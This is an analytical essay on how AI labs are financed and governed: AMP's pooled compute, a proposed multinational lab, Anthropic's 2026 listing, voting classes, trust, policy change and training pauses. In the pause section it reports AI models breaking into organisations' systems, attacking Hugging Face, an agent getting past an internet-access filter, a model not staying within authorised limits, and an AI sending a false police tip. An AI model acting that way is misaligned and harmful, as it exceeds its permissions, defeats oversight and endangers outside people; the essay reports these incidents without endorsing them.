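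A commenter replied that safety philanthropy doesn't generally reach frontier labs as discretionary capital. It mostly pays for specific projects at universities, nonprofits and small research teams. Conditions on that money could change how those groups behave, but they wouldn't affect the labs' main funding. This seems right. Donors would have to join with investors, or become investors themselves, before a frontier lab had much reason to accept their money.

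*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes something much closer to an assurance contract, but its signatories would pledge their labour. Researchers at frontier labs would promise to stop advancing AI models for a set number of months if enough of their colleagues promised the same. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would verify that they worked at a frontier lab and publish a running total of signatories at each company, but keep the names secret unless the total reached the threshold.

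Secrecy and a threshold are sensible, because a researcher who stops work alone risks their career and barely slows the lab. Researchers are also much harder to replace than investors' money, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023. But many researchers own shares that a halt would make less valuable. The proposal had only got as far as plans for a survey on the circumstances under which researchers would act.

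None of these ideas has led to funding for a new lab. The most detailed plan to fund one on safety terms is the Global Public Benefit AI Lab, which governments would control. Its backers proposed it in 2024, two years before AMP started, but AMP has made much more progress.

### How AMP's pool works

Roof's *Andreessen Horowitz General Partner Midha to Establish Compute Firm* reports Midha's departure from the venture firm and quotes his plan to "provide compute and capital to frontier AI teams". Midha founded AMP as a public benefit corporation in January 2026. He argues that small labs are short of computing power because a few very rich companies have bought most of it, and that much of what they do have sits idle.

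AMP leases computing capacity from many data centre operators and shares it among its members, but owns no data centres or chips. Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash* reports that AMP modelled itself on PJM, which coordinates electricity supply across several American states, and that Midha likens the service to a student's meal plan. A lab draws on the pool when it needs to train a model and leaves the capacity to others the rest of the time.

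AMP estimates that 30% to 40% of independent labs' computing capacity is idle. Midha told TBPN that his engineers had built a scheduling system at Google that kept its internal machines more than 95% busy. If AMP could raise a lab's use of its machines from 65% to 95%, the same chips would do about 46% more work.

It will probably find this harder than Google did. Google can interrupt one team's unimportant job to run another's urgent one, because both teams work for Google. Independent labs have paid for their time and may all want to use it at the same time, particularly when a rival has just released a new model.

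Pooling should at least get members a better price. Members can contribute money, data or their own models in return for access, according to a New York Times article republished by The Star as *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’* (2026). Some may train models together. Liam Fedus, who runs Periodic Labs, said his company would struggle to get enough computing power alone, but that labs could have a "far more serious conversation" with suppliers by combining their demand.

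AMP's *Key Facts and Figures* (2026), dated 17 May, lists six founding members:

- Periodic Labs, which uses AI and robots to look for new materials
- Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators
- ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices
- Mistral, a French developer of general-purpose models
- Arena, which ranks AI models
- Sesame, which makes conversational voice assistants

Most of these companies are not trying to build the most capable general model, so helping them adds less to the race between frontier labs than AMP's publicity might suggest. Mistral is the main exception.

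### AMP's money and investments

AMP says investors have committed $1.3 billion. The New York Times names Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and cloud companies among them. The cloud companies' investment is a little awkward, because AMP is supposed to bargain with such companies on its members' behalf.

Midha told TBPN that the $1.3 billion consists of commitments to AMP's first fund, on which AMP earns management fees and a share of the profits. That sounds like an ordinary fund with binding capital calls. He also called himself the fund's only "key man". Under a typical key-man clause, a manager must stop making new investments if a named person leaves, so AMP's members may depend on one person as well as on the backers' money.

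AMP's eventual size is unclear. AMP said publicly in May that 200 megawatts would come online by the end of 2026 and that it was targeting 1.9 gigawatts over five years. AllMind's *Compute Market is Broken* gives a plan of 1.3 gigawatts over four years and about $40 billion of equity, debt and other capital. The Information reported that Midha had been trying to raise more than $10 billion, and he told TBPN that AMP needed roughly $6.5 billion more during 2026.

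But in September, HedgeCo.Net's *Anjney Midha’s Amp Committed About $1.3 Billion for AI Ventures* (2026) still gave the same total and noted that reports described the money as committed, not as a completed fundraising. For comparison, $1.3 billion would cover about a week of the purchases and leases Anthropic must pay for over its next year.

AMP supplies computing power at cost to the companies it invests in and resells any excess at what Sources calls "a modest profit". It also has a venture arm. According to F4's *AMP PBC Activity*, a list compiled from public reports, AMP co-led a $1.1 billion round in River AI, started by the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, at a valuation of roughly $5 billion. It also joined a $113 million round in OpenRouter and was reportedly leading a round of more than $500 million in Periodic Labs. Midha helped start Periodic and works there three days a week.

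AMP invested $300 million in Anthropic, according to the TBPN interview. If that came out of the first fund, AMP has put almost a quarter of the money promised to it into one of the largest labs, although it says it exists to help smaller ones compete. This needn't stop AMP from helping them, and Anthropic has been a very good investment. But a member that competes directly with Anthropic might hesitate to share its data or models with the pool.

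### The public wealth fund

AMP has also promised to set aside "a meaningful portion" of its profits until 2030 for a public wealth fund. It estimates the fund's size at about $500 million and wants to pay local communities directly, to help with education and other effects of AI. AMP has asked the public how to distribute the money.

This resembles a small windfall clause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* notes that such a clause works only if other firms believe it. AMP has not said what percentage it will give or who could make it pay.

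The profits could also be slow to arrive. AMP sells most of its computing power at cost, so it would have to rely largely on its venture arm. Fund managers typically keep about 20% of a fund's gains, so to produce $500 million that way, AMP's investments would have to gain $2.5 billion and AMP would have to give away its entire share. A $1.3 billion fund would need to nearly triple by 2030, though a larger fund would need a smaller percentage gain.

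Midha also told TBPN that AMP would reinvest its fees and profits in more computing power. That money couldn't also go to local schools, and AMP hasn't explained how it will choose between the two. The wealth fund may do some good even if it is smaller than planned, but its payments would not depend on whether any lab developed AI safely.

### Does AMP require anything on safety?

In its public material, AMP mentions no safety conditions for members, such as requirements to publish a safety policy, let auditors in or withhold a model that fails a test. Its contracts with members aren't public and may include such conditions, but AMP would probably advertise them if they did.

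AMP's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) doesn't fill the gap. Its stated purpose is to "maximize the world’s frontier output", and *The Spinodal Moment* (Murawczyk, 2026) still described its mission that way in October, three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A PBC's directors must weigh its stated benefit, so when that benefit is more output, the duty gives them one more reason to speed up.

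Midha told TBPN that he chose PBC status partly because he did not want shareholders to sue him for selling billions of dollars of computing power at cost, which is a good use of the form. He also argued that the market supplies too little research and infrastructure because both benefit many people who don't pay for them. He said governments would normally correct this, and that AMP will act as a "self regulated utility" until they do.

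This economic argument is sound but incomplete. Under the same theory, a market will supply too much of anything that harms people outside the transaction, such as the release of a dangerous model. If AMP wants to correct market failures, it has as much reason to restrain reckless members as to supply careful ones.

AMP could be in a better position to do so than a fund that offers only money. Midha argues that money is plentiful and chips are scarce. If he is right, a lab that lost its place in the pool would struggle to find another. Suppose AMP supplied a member with computing power worth $1.5 billion, and the member could replace only 30% of it. With an even chance of detection, the limit would be 0.5 × 0.7 × $1.5 billion, or $525 million, compared with $150 million for the replaceable cash. A lab also needs computing power for as long as it operates, so the threat of losing it doesn't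 disappear after a final tranche.

However, AMP would be a reluctant enforcer because it owns shares in some of its members, and cutting one of them off would reduce the value of its investment. PJM doesn't have this problem because US federal rules bar grid operators like it from holding financial stakes in the companies that trade on their grids.

### The Global Public Benefit AI Lab

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, a campaign organised by Rufo Guerreschi, started instead with who would control the lab. In 2024 it proposed a laboratory owned jointly by many countries. Under the plan described in its *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, member states would manage the laboratory democratically, existing AI companies would contribute staff and technology for a share of revenue, and private investors would hold non-voting shares.

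The lab would need at least $15 billion to start, raised mostly through project finance, in which lenders and investors expect repayment from the project's own income and have little or no claim on its sponsors' other assets. Governments would agree in advance to license the lab's technology and buy its services, which would give investors some assurance of that income. The money would come mainly from pension funds and sovereign wealth funds.

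The campaign sought much less at first, asking for early investments of $50,000 to $300,000 and memorandums of understanding for up to $2 billion. Such memorandums usually don't oblige anyone to pay. The campaign reported 32 expert advisers, talks with three leading labs and meetings with the United Nations missions of four countries in Africa and South America. It did not report receiving any money, and there is no public sign that the lab has started work.

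Even the full $15 billion might not have lasted. It would cover about ten months of compute and infrastructure at the rate Anthropic was spending in the first half of 2026. The proposal expected the required amount to grow five to ten times a year unless researchers found more efficient methods. If it did, the lab would need $75 billion to $150 billion in its second year and at least $375 billion in its third. The lab hoped to support itself within three or four years. The sovereign wealth funds of the four countries it had consulted held a total of $130 billion.

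An assurance contract, in which binding pledges fall due only once members have promised the full $15 billion, could have helped the campaign recruit countries. No government wants to be the only large contributor to an international lab that never opens, and such a contract would have reduced that risk. The campaign instead offered the first seven states and labs to join temporary economic advantages and extra decision-making power. These rewards are worth having only if the lab succeeds, so a cautious government would still wait. An assurance contract also wouldn't have required giving early members extra power in an organisation the campaign calls democratic.

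The safety commitment is also weaker than the emphasis on human control suggests. According to Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, member states might eventually decide, after wide consultation, to relax their requirements for preventing loss of control, or even to release a superintelligence deliberately. Perhaps a body representing many countries should have that choice. But anyone who backed the lab because it promised to keep AI under human control would be relying on the member states to keep that commitment.

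In a separate pitch to existing labs, *Why should leading AI labs join an open coalition of states*, the campaign complained that the labs' promises of democratic governance sounded "more and more like empty promises". The complaint had some merit, but the campaign was asking the labs to hand over staff and intellectual property to an organisation with no money.

Other plans for international control rely on countries with more leverage. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Its members would include the United States, its close intelligence allies, and the countries essential to making advanced chips. They could both finance a lab and restrict supplies to its rivals, which Guerreschi's four countries could not. The drawback is that most of the world would have no part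 in running the project.

Bostrom (2025) proposes that people around the world buy shares in the existing corporations developing AGI, under stronger corporate governance and a framework set by governments. He thinks this is more practical than the prominent alternatives, and it avoids having to raise $15 billion for an untested organisation. The commenter who had declined to invest in Anthropic objected that the proposal would legitimise extra influence or enormous wealth for founders and early investors. Wider shareholding also spreads the profits but not necessarily control, particularly if the shares on sale carry few votes.

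### Wider access and a new gatekeeper

The case for pooling is fairly strong. A lab that gets its machines from Amazon, Google or Nvidia often takes on an investor and competitor as well, and a shared pool would give it another source of compute. Universities could study large models they can't afford to train today, and safety researchers would benefit too.

Governments have a similar problem. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that countries without frontier models must either depend on American or Chinese systems or limit their use and fall behind. Foreign suppliers could withhold their best models or impose bad terms. In 2026, Nvidia and Mistral announced their own plan to pool computing power for European companies and governments.

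However, AMP would replace several powerful suppliers with one that decides who joins, what they contribute and who goes first when there aren't enough chips. A company that Midha has invested in gets computing power at cost, and others may have to pay more or wait. Real utilities generally have to serve customers on equal terms, at prices a public regulator approves, but AMP has no such regulator. At 200 megawatts it can't do much harm as a gatekeeper, since labs can go elsewhere, but if it succeeds they will have fewer good alternatives.

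More labs could also increase the pressure to hurry, because each new competitor with enough chips gives the others more reason to worry about falling behind. Labs that share models in the pool could also catch up faster. But having more labs may benefit safety too, for example if more independent groups can test each other's systems. Which effect is larger probably depends on who gets the capacity. Giving it to materials scientists and auditors seems quite safe, but giving it to another five companies trying to build superintelligence does not.

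AMP could reduce this risk by requiring any member that trains a model above a certain size to publish a safety policy, and by suspending members that break their own. A panel with no shares in AMP or its members would have to judge breaches. The rule would cover some labs whose revenue is too low for California's law to apply in full. Some members might leave, but AMP would be asking them to keep promises they had written themselves, in exchange for machines they can't easily get elsewhere. AMP could introduce the rule much more easily now, while it is still signing its first members, than after it has invested billions of dollars in companies that might break it.

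## 2026: Anthropic's share offering and the tests of that year

Ordinary investors were competing to fund Anthropic in 2026, so it did not need a pledge fund. A $65 billion round valued it at just under $1 trillion, according to The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent regulators a draft prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors. It published the prospectus on 26 October. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

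Demand grew as the sale approached, although the buyers would have little say in how Anthropic was run. The Tech Portal reports that the company had planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each and ultimately offered about 980 million at $83. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All six make chips or rent out computing power, so about a quarter of the $107.3 billion total came from companies that benefit when AI labs buy more computing power.

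Anthropic could stop training for several months, or even withdraw a model from sale, and still pay for the purchases and leases due within a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the two sales should have brought in about $105 billion more. Together that is about 3.4 times the amount due. But its total commitments are almost four times as large as its cash, and it can't pay for all of them without far more revenue than it has now. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that leases for computing and infrastructure alone came to $417 billion in the October prospectus.

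### Who holds the votes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Public investors bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares, held mainly by business partners such as Amazon and Google, have the same claim on profits but no votes except where the law requires them. The other three classes carry votes but no claim on profits: one Class F share for the co-founders, one Class T share for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Class E shares for other employees, who can vote only on a few matters.

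The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, a limited liability company whose members are the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The final prospectus gives it no fixed number of votes, so its weight adjusts whenever Anthropic issues more shares:

Class F votes = Class A votes × 0.501 ÷ 0.499

If there are 10 billion Class A votes, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion votes. If Anthropic issues another 5 billion Class A shares, the Class F share carries about 15.06 billion. Selling new stock therefore can't end the Class F share's majority, as it eventually would with ordinary supervoting shares.

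The co-founders can keep this power while owning almost none of the company. According to the amended prospectus, the seven hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly 13% of the shares outstanding at the time of the offering. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of them could give away 98% of those shares and keep a say over the Class F vote. If all seven did, they would own about 0.25% of Anthropic and still control 50.1% of the votes.

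Each co-founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority settles most questions. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore control the Class F share. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, would need two allies to do so. Public shareholders can decide a vote only if no majority forms, for example because three members oppose three others and one abstains. The Class F share then generally splits in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a proposal that won 60% of the Class A votes would pass with 60% overall.

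### What each can decide or block

The trust elects and removes four of the seven directors. Stockholders elect the other three, who will be the two Amodeis and someone Anthropic had not yet named when Reuters described the plan in September. The board normally has to approve a merger or charter amendment before stockholders vote on it, so the trust's four directors can block either if they act together.

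| Decision | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Founder LLC | Public shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose four of the seven directors | Decides | No vote | No vote |
| Choose the other three | No vote | Decides | Decide only if the founders are deadlocked |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Can appoint directors willing to do it | No direct power | No direct power |
| Sell the company or amend its charter | Its directors can refuse to propose it | Can block it | Generally can't force or block it |
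| Curtail the trust's powers | Separate amendment rules apply | Can do it with employees' support, on Mowshowitz's reading | No decisive vote |

Suppose a new model fails a safety test. The trust's four directors want to hold it back, and the other three want to sell it. The board decides by four votes to three, and the founders' 50.1% doesn't help them, because stockholders can neither order the release nor remove the trust's directors. If Amodei released the model anyway, the four could dismiss him as chief executive. (He would remain a director for as long as the founders kept voting for him.)

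OpenAI's board also had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive in 2023, but it lost because the staff wouldn't accept the decision. Anthropic's trust could have the same trouble. The seven co-founders include the heads of computing and science as well as the chief executive and president. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, voting together, to overrule the trust, presumably through the Class E shares. Anthropic's employees could then vote with the founders instead of having to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's employees did. Many of them own stock that would lose value in a long pause, so the trustees would need considerable support among the staff to win a serious dispute with the founders.

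The trustees' backgrounds also matter. Lichtenberg lists four trustees and an empty fifth seat. The four are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair. Trustees choose directors and don't test models, so general good judgment may be enough most of the time. But they would have to recognise when their directors were being too lenient, and none of the four has made a career in AI safety.

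The board has a safety and risk committee that could help them. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, who worked in Donald Trump's first White House, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Narasimhan at least knows an industry where companies must prove a product is safe before selling it.

KSL also describes how the independent trust's power has had the odd side effect of giving a co-founder, Daniela Amodei, more influence. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because one holder, the trust, elects most of the board. Controlled companies are exempt from the rule that keeps executives off the committee that handles board nominations, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Amodei on it.

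### How the arrangement can change

The Class F share starts to expire once Founder LLC has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Anthropic takes the share back 450 days later without paying for it, about a year and a half after the number first fell below three. Founders leave the LLC if they quit, die, sell too many shares, or lose their place for "cause". Reuters says the count includes the founders' "successors", so the share may outlast the original seven if they can pass on their places.

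After that, Class A holders would elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. KSL reports that the board would be divided into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. A hostile buyer would therefore need at least two annual elections to replace most of the board. This delay would matter most if the trust had lost its powers, since a buyer can't win a majority of seats while the trust elects four of the seven directors.

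The Class T share has no expiry date. If it passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, but those provisions leave them wide discretion.

Anthropic added the founders' control shortly before the listing. According to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, it asked its existing shareholders to approve the new structure. They had good reason to agree because the listing would soon let them sell their shares at a high price. A lab's bargaining power is evidently greatest when everyone wants the next deal. Anthropic used that power to protect its founders from investors, and it could also have used it to strengthen the trust, for example by giving the trustees a veto over changes to the safety policy.

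### The risks Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic warned that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, it also warned that the structure has no direct precedent among public companies and could make it harder for anyone to buy the company or remove its directors. It added that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC or individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also said its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities.

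Such warnings help safety somewhat, because they reduce the board's legal risk in keeping an expensive promise. A shareholder who bought the stock after reading that Anthropic might give up profitable opportunities will struggle to claim later that the company hid this. The warnings don't oblige the board to keep such a promise, though.

Other parts of the prospectus are less reassuring. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to improve AI, which Mirendil is also pursuing. Yet that development may well require Anthropic to stop and check. Mowshowitz also thinks the company plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Some of this is to be expected in a document meant to sell shares, but the people who bought them may reasonably hold Anthropic to what it says.

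Anthropic gives examples of restraint. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model that was particularly good at finding ways into computer systems, which is decent evidence that it will give up sales for safety. It has also chosen not to build image or video generators. That is weaker evidence, because Anthropic says it wanted to use its computing power for research and safety instead, and a company short of chips might have made the same choice for business reasons.

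### The public benefit fund

On 18 October, eight days before it published the prospectus, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. The National reports that the fund will receive another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic had yet to announce, but only if the board approves each time. The fund can give to charities or pay groups of people directly. Anthropic named the effects of AI on jobs as one priority and committed $200 million to studying them.

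The first 5% came to 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, estimate that about 20% of Anthropic's shares are meant for the public good, counting pledges by founders and employees.

The fund's eventual size depends on how Anthropic measures each 50% rise in the company's value. It could measure each rise from the previous step, which would set the thresholds at 1.5 times the baseline, then 2.25 times, and so on. Or it could measure every rise from the original baseline, which would set them at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times. The table assumes that the board approves every increase, and does not account for dilution or any shares the fund gives away.

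| Anthropic's value compared with the baseline | Fund's stake, counting from the previous step | Fund's stake, counting from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 3 times | 9% | 13% |
| 10 times | 15% | 41% |

If the board approves none of them, the stake stays at 5%. Like the Windfall Clause, the formula gives the public a larger share as the company grows richer. But a firm that had signed the clause would owe the money, while Anthropic's board can still change its mind once the additional 2% is worth tens of billions of dollars.

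Anthropic also controls the fund, a limited liability company that it wholly owns. It has in effect set aside shares within its own group, and the public gains only when the company decides to spend them. The fund's shares are Class N, so they add no outside votes. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, is a separate charity that two attorneys general can take to court.

When Anthropic announced the fund, it said shareholders would have to approve it. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic had put the 846.8 million shares into the fund by 26 October, which implies that shareholders approved it. Neither Lichtenberg nor The National gives the result of a vote.

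The fund could do a great deal of good, but it won't make Anthropic more careful, because the formula doesn't depend on safety. It might make a pause slightly harder to justify. If the next step were at $2.25 trillion and a pause kept Anthropic's value just below it, the fund would miss out on shares worth about $45 billion, which a director could sincerely count as a loss to the public.

### The promise Anthropic dropped in February

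On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

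A serious argument for the change is that if a careful lab stops while equally capable rivals continue, the world may get the same dangerous models a few months later from people who take fewer precautions. The new policy also relies on published roadmaps and risk reports, which could make it easier for outsiders to see what Anthropic is doing.

But the new condition will rarely be met, because the leading labs tend to be close together. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, so it could hardly have claimed a significant lead then. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has such a lead. OpenAI's 2018 Charter had a similar weakness, since OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival deserved its help.

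Anthropic was not short of money when it made the change. Its valuation nearly tripled between November 2025 and May 2026, and it could almost certainly have raised funds with the old promise in place. This is evidence against the simplest financial explanation, that investors forced a desperate lab to give up its principles. Competition is a better explanation, but it is partly financial too, because a lab that falls behind will find it harder to raise its next round and pay for its chip contracts.

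The trust did not prevent the change. Under the 2024 version of the policy, the board could approve amendments after consulting the trustees, who had no veto. By February 2026 the trust was entitled to elect a majority of the directors, so it could have chosen directors who would insist on the old wording. There is no public sign that the trustees tried to do this. They may well have agreed with Anthropic's reasoning, in which case the structure worked as its designers intended even though the promise was dropped.

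On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times. This sounds stronger than Anthropic's written policy. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A shareholder or employee who wanted to hold Anthropic to Amodei's words would have to explain why a speech should count for more than the policy and the prospectus.

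### The pauses in August and September

Six months after dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic did pause some training. It had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.)

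OpenAI paused more of its work. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that was preparing its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

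At the time, Anthropic was preparing its share offering and OpenAI had confidentially filed for its own. The day after the news about GPT-6.1, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, far above that of March.

So a lab can stop some of its work for weeks and give up a planned release while raising money, even with an enormous listing in prospect. OpenAI also apparently thought investors would pay a much higher price despite the delays.

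The pauses are much weaker evidence of whether the companies' financing made them safer. Both companies had just had embarrassing incidents, and a lab with no interest in safety might also have paused training to avoid lawsuits or another break-in shortly before selling shares. Political pressure was also growing. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia, the White House said that reporting and remedying such incidents was "not optional", VandeHei and Allen write. OpenAI and Anthropic have quite different structures, yet both stopped some training within weeks of each other, which suggests that they were responding mainly to the incidents and the attention that followed.

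Neither company was under much financial strain, either. Anthropic had well over $100 billion in the bank, and OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell while it held back the next model. A harder test would be a lab with six months' cash that finds a problem, unknown to outsiders, in the only model that could pay its bills. The shelving of GPT-6.1 came closest, since internal tests revealed the problem. But OpenAI shelved it about a week after the second incident, when it could expect close outside scrutiny of anything it released.

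The pauses also lasted only several weeks. They cost the companies something, but Anthropic's cash could cover its computing bills for that long many times over. A year-long pause would give rivals time to take its customers, and investors might respond very differently. The pauses of 2026 therefore don't show that either company would accept a much more expensive one.

### What investors can do without a majority

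Anthropic's public shareholders include, or will soon include, pension funds and asset managers. Some worry about AI because they own shares in nearly every large company, so a disaster caused by one lab would hurt them. They can't outvote the founders, but they have other options.

The best time for investors to ask for better terms was before the offering, when they could have refused to buy, but few seem to have tried. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not be the cause, since founders of promising companies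 can more easily insist on it. But a fund manager who boycotted such listings would have had to explain some poor returns.

Investors can put only limited pressure on Anthropic by threatening to sell their shares later. Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index would then have to hold the stock whatever they thought of its safety policy. Most of the earlier shareholders had also agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and those with more than 0.5% of the company for up to a year. A falling share price would still affect Anthropic, because it pays staff partly in stock and will probably need to raise more money. But investors are more likely to sell because of a long pause than because of a reckless release that increases revenue.

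Shareholder resolutions can also put pressure on the board even when they fail. If 60% of the Class A votes supported a call for independent safety audits and the founders opposed it, the resolution would get about 30% of the total and fail. Directors and the press would still learn that most outside investors wanted audits, and the board would find it harder to say that shareholders had demanded speed. Such a vote would also directly affect the outcome if the founders were deadlocked.

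The record at Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through supervoting shares, is discouraging. Shareholder activists raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings for years, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, Reuters reports. The activists had identified a real risk, but they couldn't make the company act before harm occurred.

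Researchers at Oxford have studied institutional investors through six roundtables with 62 investors and 60 interviews. The sample is fairly large for this kind of research, but people who take part are probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues, and what they tell a researcher may differ from what they do when a popular stock goes on sale. Interviews also can't show whether an investor's questions changed a company's decision. The strong demand for Anthropic's shares is better evidence of what large investors will accept.

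Lenders may have more leverage than shareholders. A company negotiates the terms of each new loan, and lenders can attach conditions that don't depend on who controls the votes. Anthropic has borrowed heavily before and may do so again to meet its commitments. A group of pension funds could offer it a slightly lower interest rate if it published independent safety audits, and raise the rate if an auditor found that it had broken its own policy. On a $10 billion loan, an increase of one percentage point would cost $100 million a year. That would hardly affect Anthropic today, so a penalty large enough to matter would need far more lenders to agree on the same terms.
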